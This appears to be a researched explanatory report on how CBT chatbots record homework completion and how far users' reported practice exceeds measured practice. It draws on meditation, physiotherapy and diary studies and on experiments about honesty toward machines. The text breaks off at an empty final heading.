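# When users of CBT chatbots log exercises they have not done

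## What CBT homework is and how a chatbot records it

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured talking treatment that clinicians use mostly for depression and anxiety. It is based on the idea that thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, so habits of thinking and acting can keep a problem going, and learning different habits can weaken it. This learning takes practice, and *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Anxious and Depressed Youth* notes that a typical client sees a therapist for an hour a week. Therapists therefore ask clients to do exercises, called homework, between sessions in the situations where their difficulties arise.

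Software now sets some of this homework. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* gives an industry estimate of more than 100 mental-health chatbots, and some people use them between appointments with a human therapist. A therapist can ask to see the worksheet, or notice that a client hesitates. A chatbot usually has only the user's message that the exercise is done, which the user can send without having done it. No published study appears to have measured how often users of CBT chatbots do this. The evidence comes from related settings, such as face-to-face therapy and self-help apps, and some of it applies to chatbots better than the rest.

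### The exercises

*Supporting Homework Compliance in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (Tang and Kreindler, 2017) divides homework into reading about one's condition, self-assessment, and exercises specific to a technique or disorder. Four exercises from the last two groups make up much of what a CBT chatbot might assign.

A thought record is a short written analysis of an upsetting moment. For example, someone whose friend has not answered a message might write down the situation, the thought that came with it ("she is avoiding me"), how strong the feeling was, the evidence for and against the thought, and a more balanced version of it.

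In behavioural activation, patients plan activities that bring pleasure or a sense of mastery, because people with depression tend to drop them. A man who has stopped seeing anyone might arrange to have coffee with a neighbour on Wednesday at ten and rate his mood before and after.

Relaxation exercises lower physical tension. The example for the rest of this section is slow breathing for five minutes each evening before bed.

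In exposure, a person faces something they fear in graded steps and stays with the fear. Someone who avoids buses might ride one stop, then three, then the whole line. People with panic disorder may also spin on the spot or breathe fast to bring on the bodily sensations that frighten them.

A thought record is a document, but an exercise such as a bus ride or five minutes of breathing leaves no evidence unless the user writes it down or a device records it.

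### Why practice matters, and how much

The best evidence that homework helps comes from studies that compare therapy with and without homework. *Between-Session Homework in Clinical Training and Practice* (Ryum and Kazantzis, 2024) reports a pooled effect of d = .53 from these studies. This means the average client with homework ended up about half a standard deviation better off than the average client without it, which is conventionally considered a medium effect. *Where Does Change Actually Happen in CBT?* (Freeman, 2026) reports that roughly 62% of patients improved with homework and 38% without it in the most conservative comparison, where the therapy stayed the same and only the homework varied. These percentages add up to exactly 100, which suggests that they were not counted from patients but converted from an effect size, using a standard method that assumes half of all patients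 improve.

Other studies test whether clients who do more of their homework get better results. *The Relationship Between Homework Compliance and Therapy Outcomes* (2010) pooled 23 of them, with 2,183 participants, and found a correlation of r = .26 (95% confidence interval .19 to .33). An earlier meta-analysis, *Homework assignments in cognitive and behavioral therapy*, found a correlation of .22. A correlation of .26 means that compliance statistically accounts for about 7% of the variation in outcome.

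This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned clients at random to do their homework or skip it. Practice may have caused the improvement, but clients who were already improving may have found the exercises easier. Motivation, milder illness or a good relationship with the therapist may also have led to both the homework and the recovery. The ratings are another weakness, because a therapist who sees a client doing well may assume that the client has been practising, and the size of the correlation does vary with who did the rating.

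Some results do not fit the general pattern. *Grant Report on Anxiety-CBT* describes 51 anxious young people, some in CBT and some in relaxation therapy. More homework went with more improvement in CBT but with less improvement in relaxation therapy. The groups were small, but the finding gives reason to doubt that every completed breathing exercise is a sign of progress. *Patients' Outcome Expectations Matter in Psychological Interventions for Patients with Diabetes* found no link between homework compliance and improvement in depressive symptoms. It suggests two possible explanations: almost every participant did at least one assignment a week, which may have been enough, and a count of completed assignments does not measure how well people practised. The second explanation fits the meta-analysis by Kazantzis, Whittington and colleagues (2016), *Quantity and Quality of Homework Compliance*,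 which, as Freeman summarises it, linked outcome to the quality of clients' engagement as well as to the amount of homework they did.

There is good reason to want clients to practise, but weaker reason to think that each additional exercise they log as done improves their recovery by a fixed amount.

### One assignment from start to finish

Suppose a user tells a CBT chatbot on Monday that she lies awake worrying. The chatbot proposes five minutes of slow breathing each evening and explains why it may help. She taps "I'll try it", and the software stores an assignment with a due time. Ryum and Kazantzis recommend that human therapists also give a convincing reason for the task, agree it with the client, and talk through what might get in the way. CBT therapists also try to settle when, where and for how long the client will practise. Homework can be too demanding, and Keith Dobson, a clinical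 psychologist whom Freeman interviewed, has seen clients who want to please their therapist become overwhelmed by it.

At half past nine her phone shows a reminder. *Expanding a Health Technology Solution to Address Therapist Challenges in Implementing Homework* (Bunnell, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) reports that therapists named forgetting as one of the obstacles to homework. The platform it describes, Adhere.ly, serves human therapists and is not a chatbot, but its text message reminders usefully include a link that opens the exercise.

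The next morning, the chatbot asks the user whether she did her breathing exercise and offers the buttons "Done" and "Not this time", or an open text box. The program stores her answer in a database, typically as a yes or no with a timestamp. The conversation may be warm and detailed, but the rest of the program often uses only this entry.

If she taps "Done", the chatbot praises her and may show a streak, which is a count of consecutive days with a logged exercise. Tang and Kreindler recommend that apps emphasise completion over outcome, with reminders and graphs of progress, because symptoms improve slowly and slow progress discourages people. Dobson similarly says that therapists must reinforce a client's effort or it will stop. In a clinic, though, the praise follows a conversation about what the client did, while an app can give it after only a tap.

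If she answers "Not this time", a well-designed chatbot asks what got in the way. Nikolaos Kazantzis, who directs a CBT research unit in Melbourne, told Freeman that low engagement is "clinical data" and can mean that the task was wrong or came at the wrong time. A cruder chatbot repeats the reminder and resets the streak to zero.

In the last step, the chatbot assigns the next exercise. Tang and Kreindler describe an app for generalised anxiety disorder that asked for regular symptom ratings and, when anxiety passed a threshold, prompted the user to complete particular cognitive exercises. They suggest that an ideal app would also adjust the content and difficulty of homework to the user's progress. A chatbot that works this way treats each log entry as an accurate record of what the user did.

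### Four kinds of record

The weakest record is a tap on "done". It takes a fraction of a second and looks the same whether the user practised for five minutes, for ten seconds or not at all.

A free-text claim can give more detail than a tap. If a user writes "Did it in bed, felt silly at first, then my shoulders dropped," the chatbot can ask about those details later. The claim is still self-reported, and a user can easily invent a plausible sentence. Reported completion is the share of assigned exercises that users log as done, whether by tap or free text.

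When a user does an exercise inside the chat, the software can record evidence of it directly. This works well for a thought record, because the user does the exercise by writing the messages. The evidence for a breathing exercise is weaker, since the software can show a pacing circle for five minutes and record that the screen stayed open, but cannot detect whether anyone breathed along.

A phone's playback log can record that an audio track played from beginning to end, and a wearable's sensor log can record a change in heart rate or breathing. This is measured practice, meaning practice recorded by something other than the user's report. It can also be inaccurate, because a track can play with no one listening, and a user who has learned the exercise may practise with the phone switched off.

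Commercial products mix these records, and press coverage describes the exercises more fully than how they are recorded. The Indian Express' *Work stress or late-night overthinking?* lists Wysa, a chatbot that uses CBT techniques, as available on iOS and Android with more than 100 self-help tools, including guided meditations and visualisations. An app that plays a meditation can easily log the playback, but the article does not cover whether Wysa counts that log, or the user's own report, as completion. Earkick, a mental health companion that responds through a panda avatar, was also available in July 2026. According to The National's *They couldn't find a therapist, so they built one* (2026), it records users' interactions and correlates them with data such as sleep and movement. Those data describe the user's general state and are poor evidence that the user did a specific exercise, such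 as a breathing exercise. The same article covers Takalam, a platform in the United Arab Emirates whose AI companion, Aila, guides users through exercises between sessions with human psychologists.

Trial papers are more exact. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 38 university students did CBT exercises over 15 days with a robot, a chatbot or plain worksheets. The chatbot was a research system built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. Students using it rated their anxiety, pressed a start button that began a video and audio recording, typed their way through the exercise, and rated their anxiety again. It would have been hard to falsely claim completion, because the exercise was recorded as the student did it. However, few people would accept being filmed for a daily exercise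 at home, and the design suits exercises done in conversation far better than those done out in the world, such as riding a bus.

*Does remote match reality?* (Spies, Lang and colleagues, 2025) compares face-to-face CBT for panic disorder and agoraphobia with Mindable, a self-help app (again not a chatbot) whose developers worked from the same treatment manual. The two versions of the treatment measured "adherence" very differently. In the face-to-face study, patients rated their own homework from 0 (not at all) to 6 (completely done), and therapists separately rated its quantity and quality. In the app study, full marks required nine lessons, at least eight diary and check-up entries and at least five exercises, and users who averaged 75% or more across those parts counted as adherent. The app's count is probably more objective for lessons on a screen, but for an exposure exercise in a crowded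 shop it presumably still depends on what the user enters afterwards.

### How a log entry comes to be wrong

Lying is one of several ways in which a log can overstate what happened. The breathing exercise gives a case of each.

| Kind of inaccuracy | What happened | Does the user know the entry is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| False report | She watched television until midnight and tapped "done" to keep her streak. | Yes |
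| Performative completion | She took three deep breaths while brushing her teeth, so that she would have something to log. | Partly; she did something, but knows it was a token |
| Late filling-in | On Sunday she entered times and calmness ratings for the whole week from memory. | She knows the entries are late, and may believe them accurate |
| Honest misremembering | She practised on Tuesday and Thursday and sincerely recalls Wednesday too. | No |
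| Misunderstanding | She listened to the instructions and thought that listening was the exercise. | No |

Over-reporting covers any excess of reported over measured practice, whichever row it comes from. A gap between log and sensor therefore does not by itself show that anyone lied. Users can also under-report. Someone who does a five-minute breathing exercise and falls asleep, as intended, may never log it.

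The boundaries between the rows are not sharp. Filling in a record late becomes false reporting when the user stops trying to remember and makes up numbers. Tang and Kreindler note that recall bias can distort records people complete afterwards on paper, and that apps can reduce the problem by prompting for an entry in the moment. But a prompt does not stop a user from answering untruthfully. Performative completion is even harder to identify because it depends on the user's purpose, which no log records. Three breaths may be a token gesture from one user and a real first attempt from another who is too depressed to manage five minutes, and good CBT practice favours starting small.

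The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Clearer instructions help a user who misunderstood the task but not one protecting a streak. In Bunnell and colleagues' focus groups, therapists and clinic leaders raised insufficient instruction or rationale in 6 of 44 coded remarks and lack of motivation in 7. Those are clinicians' impressions of their clients, from a small sample, but they are a reason not to treat every doubtful entry as dishonest.

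### What it means to reward a log entry

Some software learns from its users which messages to send. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which nobody has to tell the program which action is best or why. The program, called the agent, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. It then adjusts itself so that actions that earned higher rewards become more likely in similar situations.

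A completion reward is a signal that rises when the user logs an exercise as done. For example, an agent might choose between sending a reminder at eight o'clock and sending one at ten. Its developers set the reward to 1 on evenings when the user logs the breathing exercise as done and 0 on other evenings. If the later reminder averages 0.6 over many evenings and the earlier one 0.5, the agent will gradually send more reminders at ten.

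Logged homework is an attractive measure for developers because homework helps, symptoms take weeks to change, and a log entry arrives the next morning at no cost. But the agent receives only the number recorded in the log. If users log an exercise with a tap, someone who did five minutes of breathing and someone who skipped it to watch television both score 1 when they tap.

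## How far reported practice exceeds measured practice

### What clients admit

In *Lying in psychotherapy* (2015), Blanchard and Farber asked 547 adult psychotherapy patients in an online survey what they had been dishonest about, to what extent and why. Ninety-three percent reported lying to their therapist, and 72.6% reported lying about the therapy itself. They had pretended to like the therapist's comments or to find the therapy effective, or had given false reasons for missing a session, often out of politeness.

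None of these figures is specific to homework. A client who pretends that therapy is working may well pretend to have practised too, but the figures do not measure how many do.

The survey also measured how many clients had lied, not how often they had lied. The 93% includes a client who lied once in three years as well as one who lies every week, so the figure does not show what share of homework reports is false. Some respondents may also have hidden things from the researchers, as they had from their therapists. But Blanchard and Farber found higher rates than earlier research, which suggests that many people will tell a researcher what they kept from a therapist.

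People can also confess only to what they know is untrue, so confessions leave out honest misremembering. To find these errors, researchers need a second record of the same practice.

### Meditation

*Objective and subjective adherence in mindfulness meditation trials* (Wahbeh and Oken, 2012) compared reported and recorded practice in 20 people who meditated at home, an exercise similar to the slow breathing that a CBT chatbot might assign. A program called iMINDr, running on a handheld Apple device, delivered the meditation and logged the minutes, and participants separately reported how much they had practised. They reported 86% of the possible minutes, while the program recorded 76%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = .02). The reports were about 13% higher than the record.

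The two measures also correlated strongly (r = .82), so the people who reported the most practice had generally done the most. A researcher who only wanted to rank participants could have used the self-reports. But the correlation does not show that the reports were accurate, because it would be just as strong if everyone had added ten minutes to their actual practice time.

Wahbeh and Oken looked for traits that predicted recorded and reported practice. None predicted recorded practice, but better-educated participants reported more practice. Education may make people keener to look diligent, but the evidence is weak because the researchers tested at least ten predictors, and one result at p = .04 is roughly what chance would produce. They also state that education accounted for 47% of the variation in reported practice, but their test statistic implies about 22%. The larger number looks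 like a correlation of .47 misread as a percentage.

The gap was wider in a Toronto trial of a nine-week mindfulness course for people aged 60 and over with memory or other cognitive complaints. Tran, Donnelly and colleagues lent participants tablets with a meditation app and asked them to keep a paper diary (*Mindfulness-based stress reduction for community-dwelling older adults with subjective cognitive decline*, 2023). Over 13 weeks, eight tablet users recorded an average of 131.6 minutes of formal practice a week in their diaries, while the app logged 96.4.

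Tran and colleagues describe this as inflation of 27% and call it acceptable. They divide the difference of 35.2 minutes by the diary figure. Dividing it by the tablet figure, which is the usual way to express an excess over a measurement, gives 37%. Both calculations are correct, but anyone comparing studies has to use the same one for each.

Participants' diaries recorded 37 percent more meditation than their tablets did, a difference of about six minutes a day, six days a week (22 minutes against 16). Rounding 16 minutes up to 20 would account for most of that gap. Poor memory is another obvious possible explanation, because the participants were chosen for their cognitive complaints. The tablets may also have missed some practice. One participant, aged 74, told the researchers that the course CDs had been useful during a stay in a trailer without Wi-Fi. Participants could correctly record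 such sessions in their diaries, but the app would not log them.

### Physical exercise

Physiotherapists also assign exercises to do at home, and sensors can track movement more easily than thought. In *Nonsurgical management of hallux valgus*, Menz, Lim and colleagues (2023) describe a pilot trial with 28 Australian women with painful bunions. Fourteen received special shoes, insoles and a programme of foot exercises for 12 weeks.

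The comparison is firmer for the shoes and insoles, because a small temperature sensor inside the insole recorded when the woman was wearing it. The researchers counted a woman as adherent if she averaged at least five hours of wear a day. Eight of the 14 women (57%) met that standard according to their diaries, which covered four weeks at a time, but only two (14%) met it according to the sensor.

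The standard for the exercises was 24 of the 36 scheduled sessions. Six of the 14 women (43%) were above it according to their diaries, but only one (7%) according to the exercise app. (One passage in the paper gives the diary figure as 34%, but no whole number of women out of 14 makes 34%, so the digits were probably swapped.) The app demonstrated the exercises on a phone, and the paper doesn't describe any motion sensor used to count sessions. If a woman had learned the routine and did it without her phone, the app would presumably miss the session. Part of the difference may therefore be exercise that the app didn't record.

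Cut-offs can also make a modest exaggeration look very large. A woman who wore the shoes for four and a half hours a day and wrote down five moved from one category to the other, though she overstated her wear by only 11%. The trial also ran during Melbourne's COVID-19 lockdowns, when people had little use for outdoor shoes, and four of the 14 women did not complete it. Even so, Menz and colleagues found very little association between reported wear and the wear the devices recorded. This is a worse result than in meditation, where the reports put people in roughly the right order.

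Menz and colleagues compare their result with a study by Nicolson and others of people with knee osteoarthritis. Nicolson's team hid accelerometers, which record movement, in the ankle weights that participants used for their exercises. The diaries again overstated how much exercise participants had done. Because the sensors were hidden, participants could not adjust their exercise or their diaries to suit them.

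A truthful report can overstate practice too. *Efficacy of live feedback to improve objectively monitored compliance* (Riel, Matthews and colleagues, 2016) describes a planned trial for teenagers with knee pain who exercise with an elastic band. A sensor on the band measures how long each stretch lasts. The instructions call for eight seconds per repetition, but the team expected about six and a half from teenagers without live feedback, based on its own earlier measurements. A teenager who finishes every repetition at that speed can honestly log the session as done after only about four-fifths of the prescribed time under load. The same could happen when someone hurries through a breathing exercise.

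### The diary that recorded when it was opened

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns symptom diaries rather than exercises. In *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries* (2002), Stone, Shiffman and colleagues examined whether patients fill in these diaries when they are supposed to. Doctors use the diaries because people remember past pain badly, and a patient who fills one in days late is relying on memory again. *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) gives a fuller account of the experiment.

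The researchers assigned 80 adults with chronic pain to a paper diary or an electronic one. Each patient was to record their pain at 10 a.m., 4 p.m. and 8 p.m. every day for 21 days. The electronic diary stamped each entry with the time. Patients with the paper diary wrote the time on each card themselves. They did not know that a chip in the diary's binder recorded when they opened and closed it.

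The paper group handed in cards for 90% of the assigned times, each marked with a time within 15 minutes of the assigned one. Only 11% of the written times matched the chip's record of when the binder was opened. On 32% of study days nobody opened the binder, yet the patients handed in more than 90% of the cards for those days. In the electronic group, 94% of entries were made on time.

Each patient was supposed to fill in 63 cards. The average patient in the paper group handed in about 57. The patient had opened the binder at the right time for about seven of these. Another 18 or so were for days when the patient never opened the binder, so they must have been written on a different day. The remaining 32 were for days when the patient did open the binder, but not around the time on the card. Some of those may have been an hour or two late, and others may have been filled in as a batch.

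The patients who wrote "4 p.m." on a card for a day when they never touched the diary almost certainly knew the time was false. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary patients will enter a false time when a form expects a particular one and they see no sign of a check. But they were misreporting when they wrote the entry, and the pain rating on the same card may have been an honest attempt to remember that afternoon's pain. In the terms used for the breathing exercise, this is late filling-in with a false time added, so it does not show how many patients would claim an exercise they had skipped.

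The 94% figure has a similar limit. Patients answered the electronic diary promptly, helped by features designed to make them do so, but nobody checked whether their answers were true. A chatbot could likewise receive replies to 94% of its morning questions, and its developers still wouldn't know how many people had done their breathing exercises.

Several of the researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Invivodata, which supplied electronic diaries for clinical trials, supported the study in kind. Shiffman was one of its founders, Michael Hufford was its director of scientific affairs, and Stone was vice-chair of its scientific advisory board. The researchers disclosed these roles. A chip's log of openings leaves less room for interpretation than a rating would, but choosing which devices to compare and how to set up each one still required judgment.

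Members of the same team then tested whether an alarm would improve compliance with the paper diary. Broderick, Schwartz and colleagues (2003), in *Signaling does not adequately improve diary compliance*, gave 27 adults with chronic pain an instrumented paper diary for 24 days, with the same three daily entries and a sound to remind them. They concluded that the reminder did not improve compliance enough. If that is right, forgetting was only part of the problem, since a reminder would have dealt with forgetting.

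Patients with asthma often measure their peak flow, the speed at which they can blow air out, and write down the readings. According to *Analysis of adherence to peak flow monitoring when recording of data is electronic* (Reddel, Toelle and colleagues, 2002), studies with electronic meters had found poor adherence and falsified data, confirming doctors' suspicions about the paper records. This is closer to a false homework log than the pain diary is, because a patient can remember yesterday's pain but has to make up a peak flow reading that nobody took.

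Electronic diaries do not by themselves make people record things promptly, either. In a study of Parkinson's disease, *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries to track motor fluctuations in Parkinson's disease*, 34 people kept an electronic diary of their symptoms in half-hour steps on six days. On average, 18 of them responded within about an hour, while 15 others took more than four hours and missed about 71 of 288 possible entries. The time stamps showed the delays but did not prevent them, and an answer given four hours late still depends on memory.

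### The argument over paper diaries

Researchers now repeat Stone and colleagues' result as a general fact. The review *Factors That Influence the Use of Electronic Diaries in Health Care* states that on a third of days, paper diaries contain entries even though nobody opened the booklet that day, and that patients complete them in the car park before seeing the clinician. That share closely matches the 32% from the 21-day study of chronic pain patients, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same everywhere.

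The main challenge came from *Paper or plastic?* (Green, Rafaeli and colleagues, 2006), which reported three studies. In the first, a device signalled participants at random moments, and they filled in a paper diary and noted the time. Those times closely matched the signals. Someone who left the diary until bedtime would have had to guess a series of unpredictable times, and Green and colleagues considered it implausible that participants had fabricated the matches. A participant could perhaps have jotted down the time of each signal and answered the questions later, but even that takes more care than most of Stone and colleagues' patients seem to have shown.

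Green and colleagues also objected to the design of the earlier comparison. As O'Connor and Ferguson (2008) summarise the argument in *Studying the natural history of behaviour*, Stone and colleagues' paper and electronic diary groups also differed in whether they knew that someone was monitoring them, whether they received feedback about their compliance, and how motivated they were. Any of these could have produced part of the difference between 11% and 94%. Green and colleagues concluded that compliance depends more on a study's design and its participants' motivation than on the diary's format.

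Researchers also disagreed about how much late entries matter. Green and colleagues found that paper and electronic diaries produced closely matching data. A psychologist who wants to know whether people feel worse on stressful days may therefore reach the same conclusion with either. Three groups of researchers, including Broderick and Stone, published comments. Green and colleagues replied in *Paper or plastic revisited* (2006) that they had found more agreement than disagreement, that all diary methods needed continued scrutiny, and that paper still had a place.

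For homework logs, the objection about monitoring matters more than the reassurance about data quality. The reassurance concerns averages and relationships across many entries, which can hold up even when individual entries are quite careless. But a chatbot that chooses tonight's exercise based on this morning's "done" relies on that single entry being true. Neither side checked whether people had done what they wrote down, since a symptom diary has no task to complete apart from the diary itself.

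### Whether people knew about the second record

If people report more carefully when they know about a check, the gap between reported and measured practice should be larger in studies that hid the check. The last column of the table gives the reported figure divided by the measured one.

| Study | People | What the figures count | Reported | Measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wahbeh and Oken | 20 people in meditation trials | Share of possible minutes | 86% | 76% | 1.1 |
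| Tran and colleagues | 8 older adults with cognitive complaints | Minutes of meditation a week | 131.6 | 96.4 | 1.4 |
| Menz and colleagues, shoes and insoles | 14 women with bunions | Share averaging five hours' wear a day | 57% | 14% | 4 |
| Menz and colleagues, exercises | The same 14 women | Share completing 24 of 36 sessions | 43% | 7% | 6 |
| Stone and colleagues, paper diary | Adults with chronic pain | Share of entries made at the assigned time | 90% | 11% | 8 |

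At first sight, the ratios of reported to measured practice fit the pattern. They are lowest for the meditators, who practised with the same device that recorded them and could easily have guessed that it was doing so. The pain patients, who did not know about the chip, have the highest ratio.

But the studies differ in almost everything else too. The meditation figures are amounts of practice, Menz and colleagues' are shares of people above a cut-off, and Stone and colleagues' are based on whether people filled in cards within 15 minutes of the set time. A stricter standard lowers the measured figure whether or not anybody knows about the sensor. A card filled in half an hour late fails Stone and colleagues' test, but meditation done half an hour late still counts in full in Wahbeh and Oken's study. The effect of secrecy therefore cannot be separated from the effect of what the researchers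 chose to count using these ratios.

Separating them would take an experiment in which everyone does the same exercise with the same sensor, but only half the participants know about the sensor. None of these studies did that. Stone and colleagues came closest. One of their groups knew about its time stamps and another did not know about its chip, but the two groups also used different diaries.

Knowing about a check could also narrow the gap, either because people do more of the exercise or because they do the same amount and report it more honestly. The two have different consequences for the patient. Riel and colleagues expected people to do more, and wrote that their sensor could improve compliance because the teenagers knew it was recording them. Stone and colleagues' numbers also fit that explanation. The paper group claimed 90% compliance and the electronic group achieved 94%, so the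 groups would have looked equally reliable from their submitted entries alone, although they differed in how much they did on time.

### Why a gap is not a lie rate

A ratio of 1.4 does not mean that people invented the extra 0.4. Suppose a chatbot assigns 100 breathing exercises with an audio track, and the app keeps a playback log that users do not see.

| | Track played | Track not played | Total |
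|---|---|---|---|
| User logged "done" | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| User did not log "done" | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Reported completion is 80% and measured practice is 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap equals the 25 exercises that users logged without playback minus the five that they played but did not log, perhaps because they fell asleep. It therefore understates over-reporting. If users had played 25 exercises without logging them, the gap would have been zero, even though 25 logged exercises would still have had no playback.

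Suppose that in ten of the 25 claims without playback, the user knew the exercise by heart and did it without the phone. In six, the user misremembered the day or misunderstood the task, and in nine, the user knew the claim was untrue. Suppose also that in three of the 55 claims with playback, the user let the track run in an empty room and then tapped "done". Then 12 of the 80 claims, or 15%, were knowingly false. Counting the whole gap of 20 as lies would give 25%.

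Other assumptions reverse the error. If all 25 users had known their claims were untrue, 28 of 80 reports (35%) would be false, with the totals in the table unchanged. The lie rate cannot be calculated from reported and measured totals because it depends on what users did away from the device and what they believed when they logged the exercise.

Averages also hide how the gap is spread across people. Wahbeh and Oken's participants over-reported by ten points on average. The average and the test statistic would have been the same if 15 of the 20 had reported their practice exactly and five had each claimed 40 points too much, or if nearly everyone had been a little inaccurate, with most reporting too much and perhaps three in ten too little. A developer therefore can't tell from the published summary whether a few people are making large false claims or a whole group is guessing at minutes,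 and would respond to these quite differently.

Errors in the recording device can make the gap between reported and measured practice look larger or smaller than it is. The gap looks larger when the playback log misses practice, and smaller when a track plays but nobody listens. Performative completion also makes it look smaller if the user leaves the track running, because both records then show the exercise as done.

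There is still strong evidence that some people knowingly misreport. Innocent explanations do not account for the cards filled in for days when the binder stayed shut, or for the falsified peak flow readings. These cases show that patients with ordinary reasons to keep a record sometimes misreport knowingly, but they do not provide a rate that can be applied to homework.

### What this means for chatbot logs

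No published study appears to have compared what users tell a CBT chatbot about their homework with a separate record of whether they did it. One trial filmed students doing CBT exercises with a chatbot, but the students made no separate report of their practice to compare with the film.

The meditation studies are the closest evidence for exercises such as slow breathing. They suggest that people over-report how much they practise by somewhere between a tenth and two-fifths, but they covered 28 people who had volunteered for research and mostly stayed with it. Users who download an app when they feel bad one night and lose interest within a fortnight may behave differently. They might over-report more, because they practise less and the app keeps prompting them. They might also stop responding, which would leave gaps in the log rather than false entries.

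The pain diary findings apply only partly to chatbots. A chatbot's software records the time of each answer, so a user cannot hand in a week of backdated cards as Stone and colleagues' patients did. If the chatbot lets users fill in missed days, some of that problem returns, because the recorded time doesn't show when they practised.

None of these comparisons covers exposure or behavioural activation, where the exercise takes place outside the chat, such as riding a bus or having coffee with a neighbour. The bunion trial is the closest in one respect, because the women had to fit a tiresome routine into their lives unobserved, and it produced some of the largest gaps between reported and measured practice. But avoiding a bus out of fear is different from not wearing unattractive shoes, and a person who has avoided the bus may be more ashamed to say so. Thought records written inside the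 chat need no such comparison, though the software cannot distinguish a considered answer from one typed to fill the box.

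## Whether people are more or less honest with a chatbot

When a chatbot asks a user in the morning about a breathing exercise she skipped, she may find either answer uncomfortable. Admitting that she skipped it is embarrassing because she had agreed to do it. If she lies, she may feel guilty about lying or worry about what the listener would think if the lie came out.

Replacing a human therapist with a chatbot probably makes a user less uncomfortable about both admitting that she skipped an exercise and lying about it. If she thinks the software will not judge her, she may find it easier to tap "Not this time". But lying to software may also feel less wrong than lying to a person, which would make it easier to tap "Done". Whether she is more honest with the chatbot depends on which discomfort decreases more.

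Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately. In honesty games, people earn money by lying about something that is not embarrassing, such as a coin toss. In disclosure studies, people answer embarrassing questions, but the only reward for lying is a better impression. A homework report combines an embarrassing truth with a reward for lying.

### Lying for money

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) tested whether people lie more when no person receives their report. In 2013 and 2014, the researchers asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss paid two Swiss francs, or about two dollars. Some students reported to an experimenter, either on a voice call without video or by typed chat. Others filled in an online form or answered a recording of an experimenter's voice.

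Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but the researchers could estimate how much each group lied. Honest students would report about half their tosses as wins. If a group reports 60 wins in 100 tosses, about 50 were real wins, and the students reported about 10 of the 50 losing tosses as wins. The group therefore misreported about 20% of its losing tosses.

| How students reported | Who or what received the report | Students | Losing tosses reported as wins |
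|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call | An experimenter | 152 | 7.6% |
| Typed chat | An experimenter | 86 | 11.8% |
| Voice call | A recorded voice | 69 | 20.2% |
| Online form | Nobody at that moment | 161 | 23.4% |

Students misreported about three times as many losing tosses on the form as on a call with a person. The average student gained only about 2.30 francs by lying on the form and about 0.75 francs by lying to the experimenter on a call.

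Students misreported 9% of losing tosses to a person and 22% to a machine, when the two human conditions are combined and the two machine conditions are combined. A summary from the University of Michigan School of Information gives the same figures as the share of people who cheated, but the experiment cannot show how many students cheated. The "bot" in the summary was either a form or a recording, and neither could hold a conversation.

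Maréchal and colleagues think the difference arose because students cared about how they looked to the person receiving the report. In a separate survey, 156 people imagined reporting to the experimenter and to the recording, and they expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion when reporting to the recording. Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain the difference. The experimenters knew every student's name in all four conditions and promised not to ask follow-up questions, and students who disliked taking risks cheated about as much as the others.

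Students who reported to a machine also told bigger lies. Of these students, 20.9% claimed eight or more wins out of ten, compared with 8.4% of those who reported to a person and about 5.5% expected if everyone reported honestly. Claims of six or seven wins were about equally common in both groups, so reporting to a person seems to have discouraged mainly the lies that looked suspicious.

It is believable that someone did five minutes of breathing homework last night, so people may falsely claim this to a human therapist nearly as often as to a chatbot. The difference might show up only in less believable claims, such as having done the exercise sixty evenings in a row.

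A second experiment, with 380 new students, tested whether people who lie more prefer to report to machines. The students reported one set of tosses on a form, then chose whether to report the next set by form or by call. They were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in the first set. CBT chatbots may attract some users who would rather not account for themselves to a person, but people also choose them because therapists are expensive or hard to find.

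Maréchal and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer reports, but those experiments changed both the mode of communication and the presence of a person at the same time.

*Would I lie to you?* (Biener and Waeber, 2024) used an actual chatbot. Participants privately saw the result of a random draw that affected their pay, then reported it to either a chatbot or a person. The researchers also varied how strongly the chat partner signalled agency, roughly the ability to think and act for itself. These signals made participants more honest with a person but not with a chatbot. When the signals were present, participants were more honest with a person than with a chatbot. But they were just as honest on a standard online form as in a chat with a person.

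That last result conflicts with the Zurich experiment, where students misreported about twice as many losing tosses on the form as in a typed chat with a person. The difference in tasks or participants could explain the conflict. Both studies give developers reason to doubt that an automated conversation will get more truthful reports than a plain form. In Zurich, students misreported about as much to the recorded voice as on the form, and in Biener and Waeber's experiment, adding signals of agency to the chatbot did not make people more honest with it.

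### Why lying to a machine may feel less wrong

Consumer researchers have looked at similar behaviour outside coin-toss games. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, argue that people behave less ethically towards an AI agent because they expect to feel less guilty. They ruled out several other explanations, including differences in how warm, competent or good at detecting dishonesty the agent seemed. Rohden and Espartel, in *Understanding the impact of technology interaction on dysfunctional consumer behavior*, instead emphasise the role of judgement by others. In one of their two experiments, which involved an online request for compensation, people behaved less ethically when they dealt with AI.

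A user who lies about her homework because the chatbot won't think less of her might stop if she knew her therapist would read the log. But a user who feels no guilt because deceiving a program doesn't feel like deceiving anyone might carry on, at least until she thinks of the log as a message to a person.

In *You could lie to a health chatbot* (2024), the ethicist Dominic Wilkinson asks whether lying to software is less wrong than lying to a person. He imagines a patient on a waiting list for surgery who tells a hospital's chatbot that her symptoms have worsened when they haven't. He doubts that anyone can wrong a chatbot by deceiving it, since it has no mind. But if the lie moves her up the list, another patient has to wait longer, and Wilkinson considers this unfairness potentially the most important objection to lying.

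A false homework log is easier to excuse because it takes no one else's place in a queue and earns no money. Wilkinson's remaining objections concern the liar herself, such as the damage to her habit of honesty, and a tired user is unlikely to weigh those for long. The lie can still harm her treatment, but she may not realise this if she thinks of the log as a record of good behaviour.

### Admitting something embarrassing

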